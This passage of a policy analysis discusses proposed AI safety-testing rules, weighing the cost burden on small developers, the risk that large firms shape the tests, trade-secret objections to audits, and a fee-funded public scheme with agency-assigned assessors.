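Lawmakers exempt smaller companies because much of the cost of a safety case is the same whatever a company's size. A $20 million assessment takes 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Large companies may therefore gain from a strict rule despite its cost, because it can remove their competitors. In a similar case, the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had sharply reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies, while large ones made up for part or all of their losses because they faced less competition.

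This gives some support to the suspicion that AI companies want regulation to shut out rivals, but the current proposals don't fit it well because they exempt small competitors. Lehane wants the requirements to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not to start-ups. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, also said that it focused oversight on the largest developers. A more plausible worry is that the large companies will influence what the tests measure and who runs them. They could then present a pass as proof of safety, which would help them a good deal in court and with customers.

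Objections to testing can be just as self-interested. NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained that an earlier federal draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, according to Roll Call. Lawmakers can address that concern without giving up audits by requiring auditors to keep trade secrets confidential, as financial auditors do.

Lawmakers could keep small companies in the market without exempting dangerous models. A public fund, financed by fees from developers in proportion to their revenue, could pay for the assessments so that small companies could afford them. An agency could assign the assessors so that no developer chose its own. Some small companies would still fail to show that a very capable model was safe enough, and they would have to hold it back, as a large company would.
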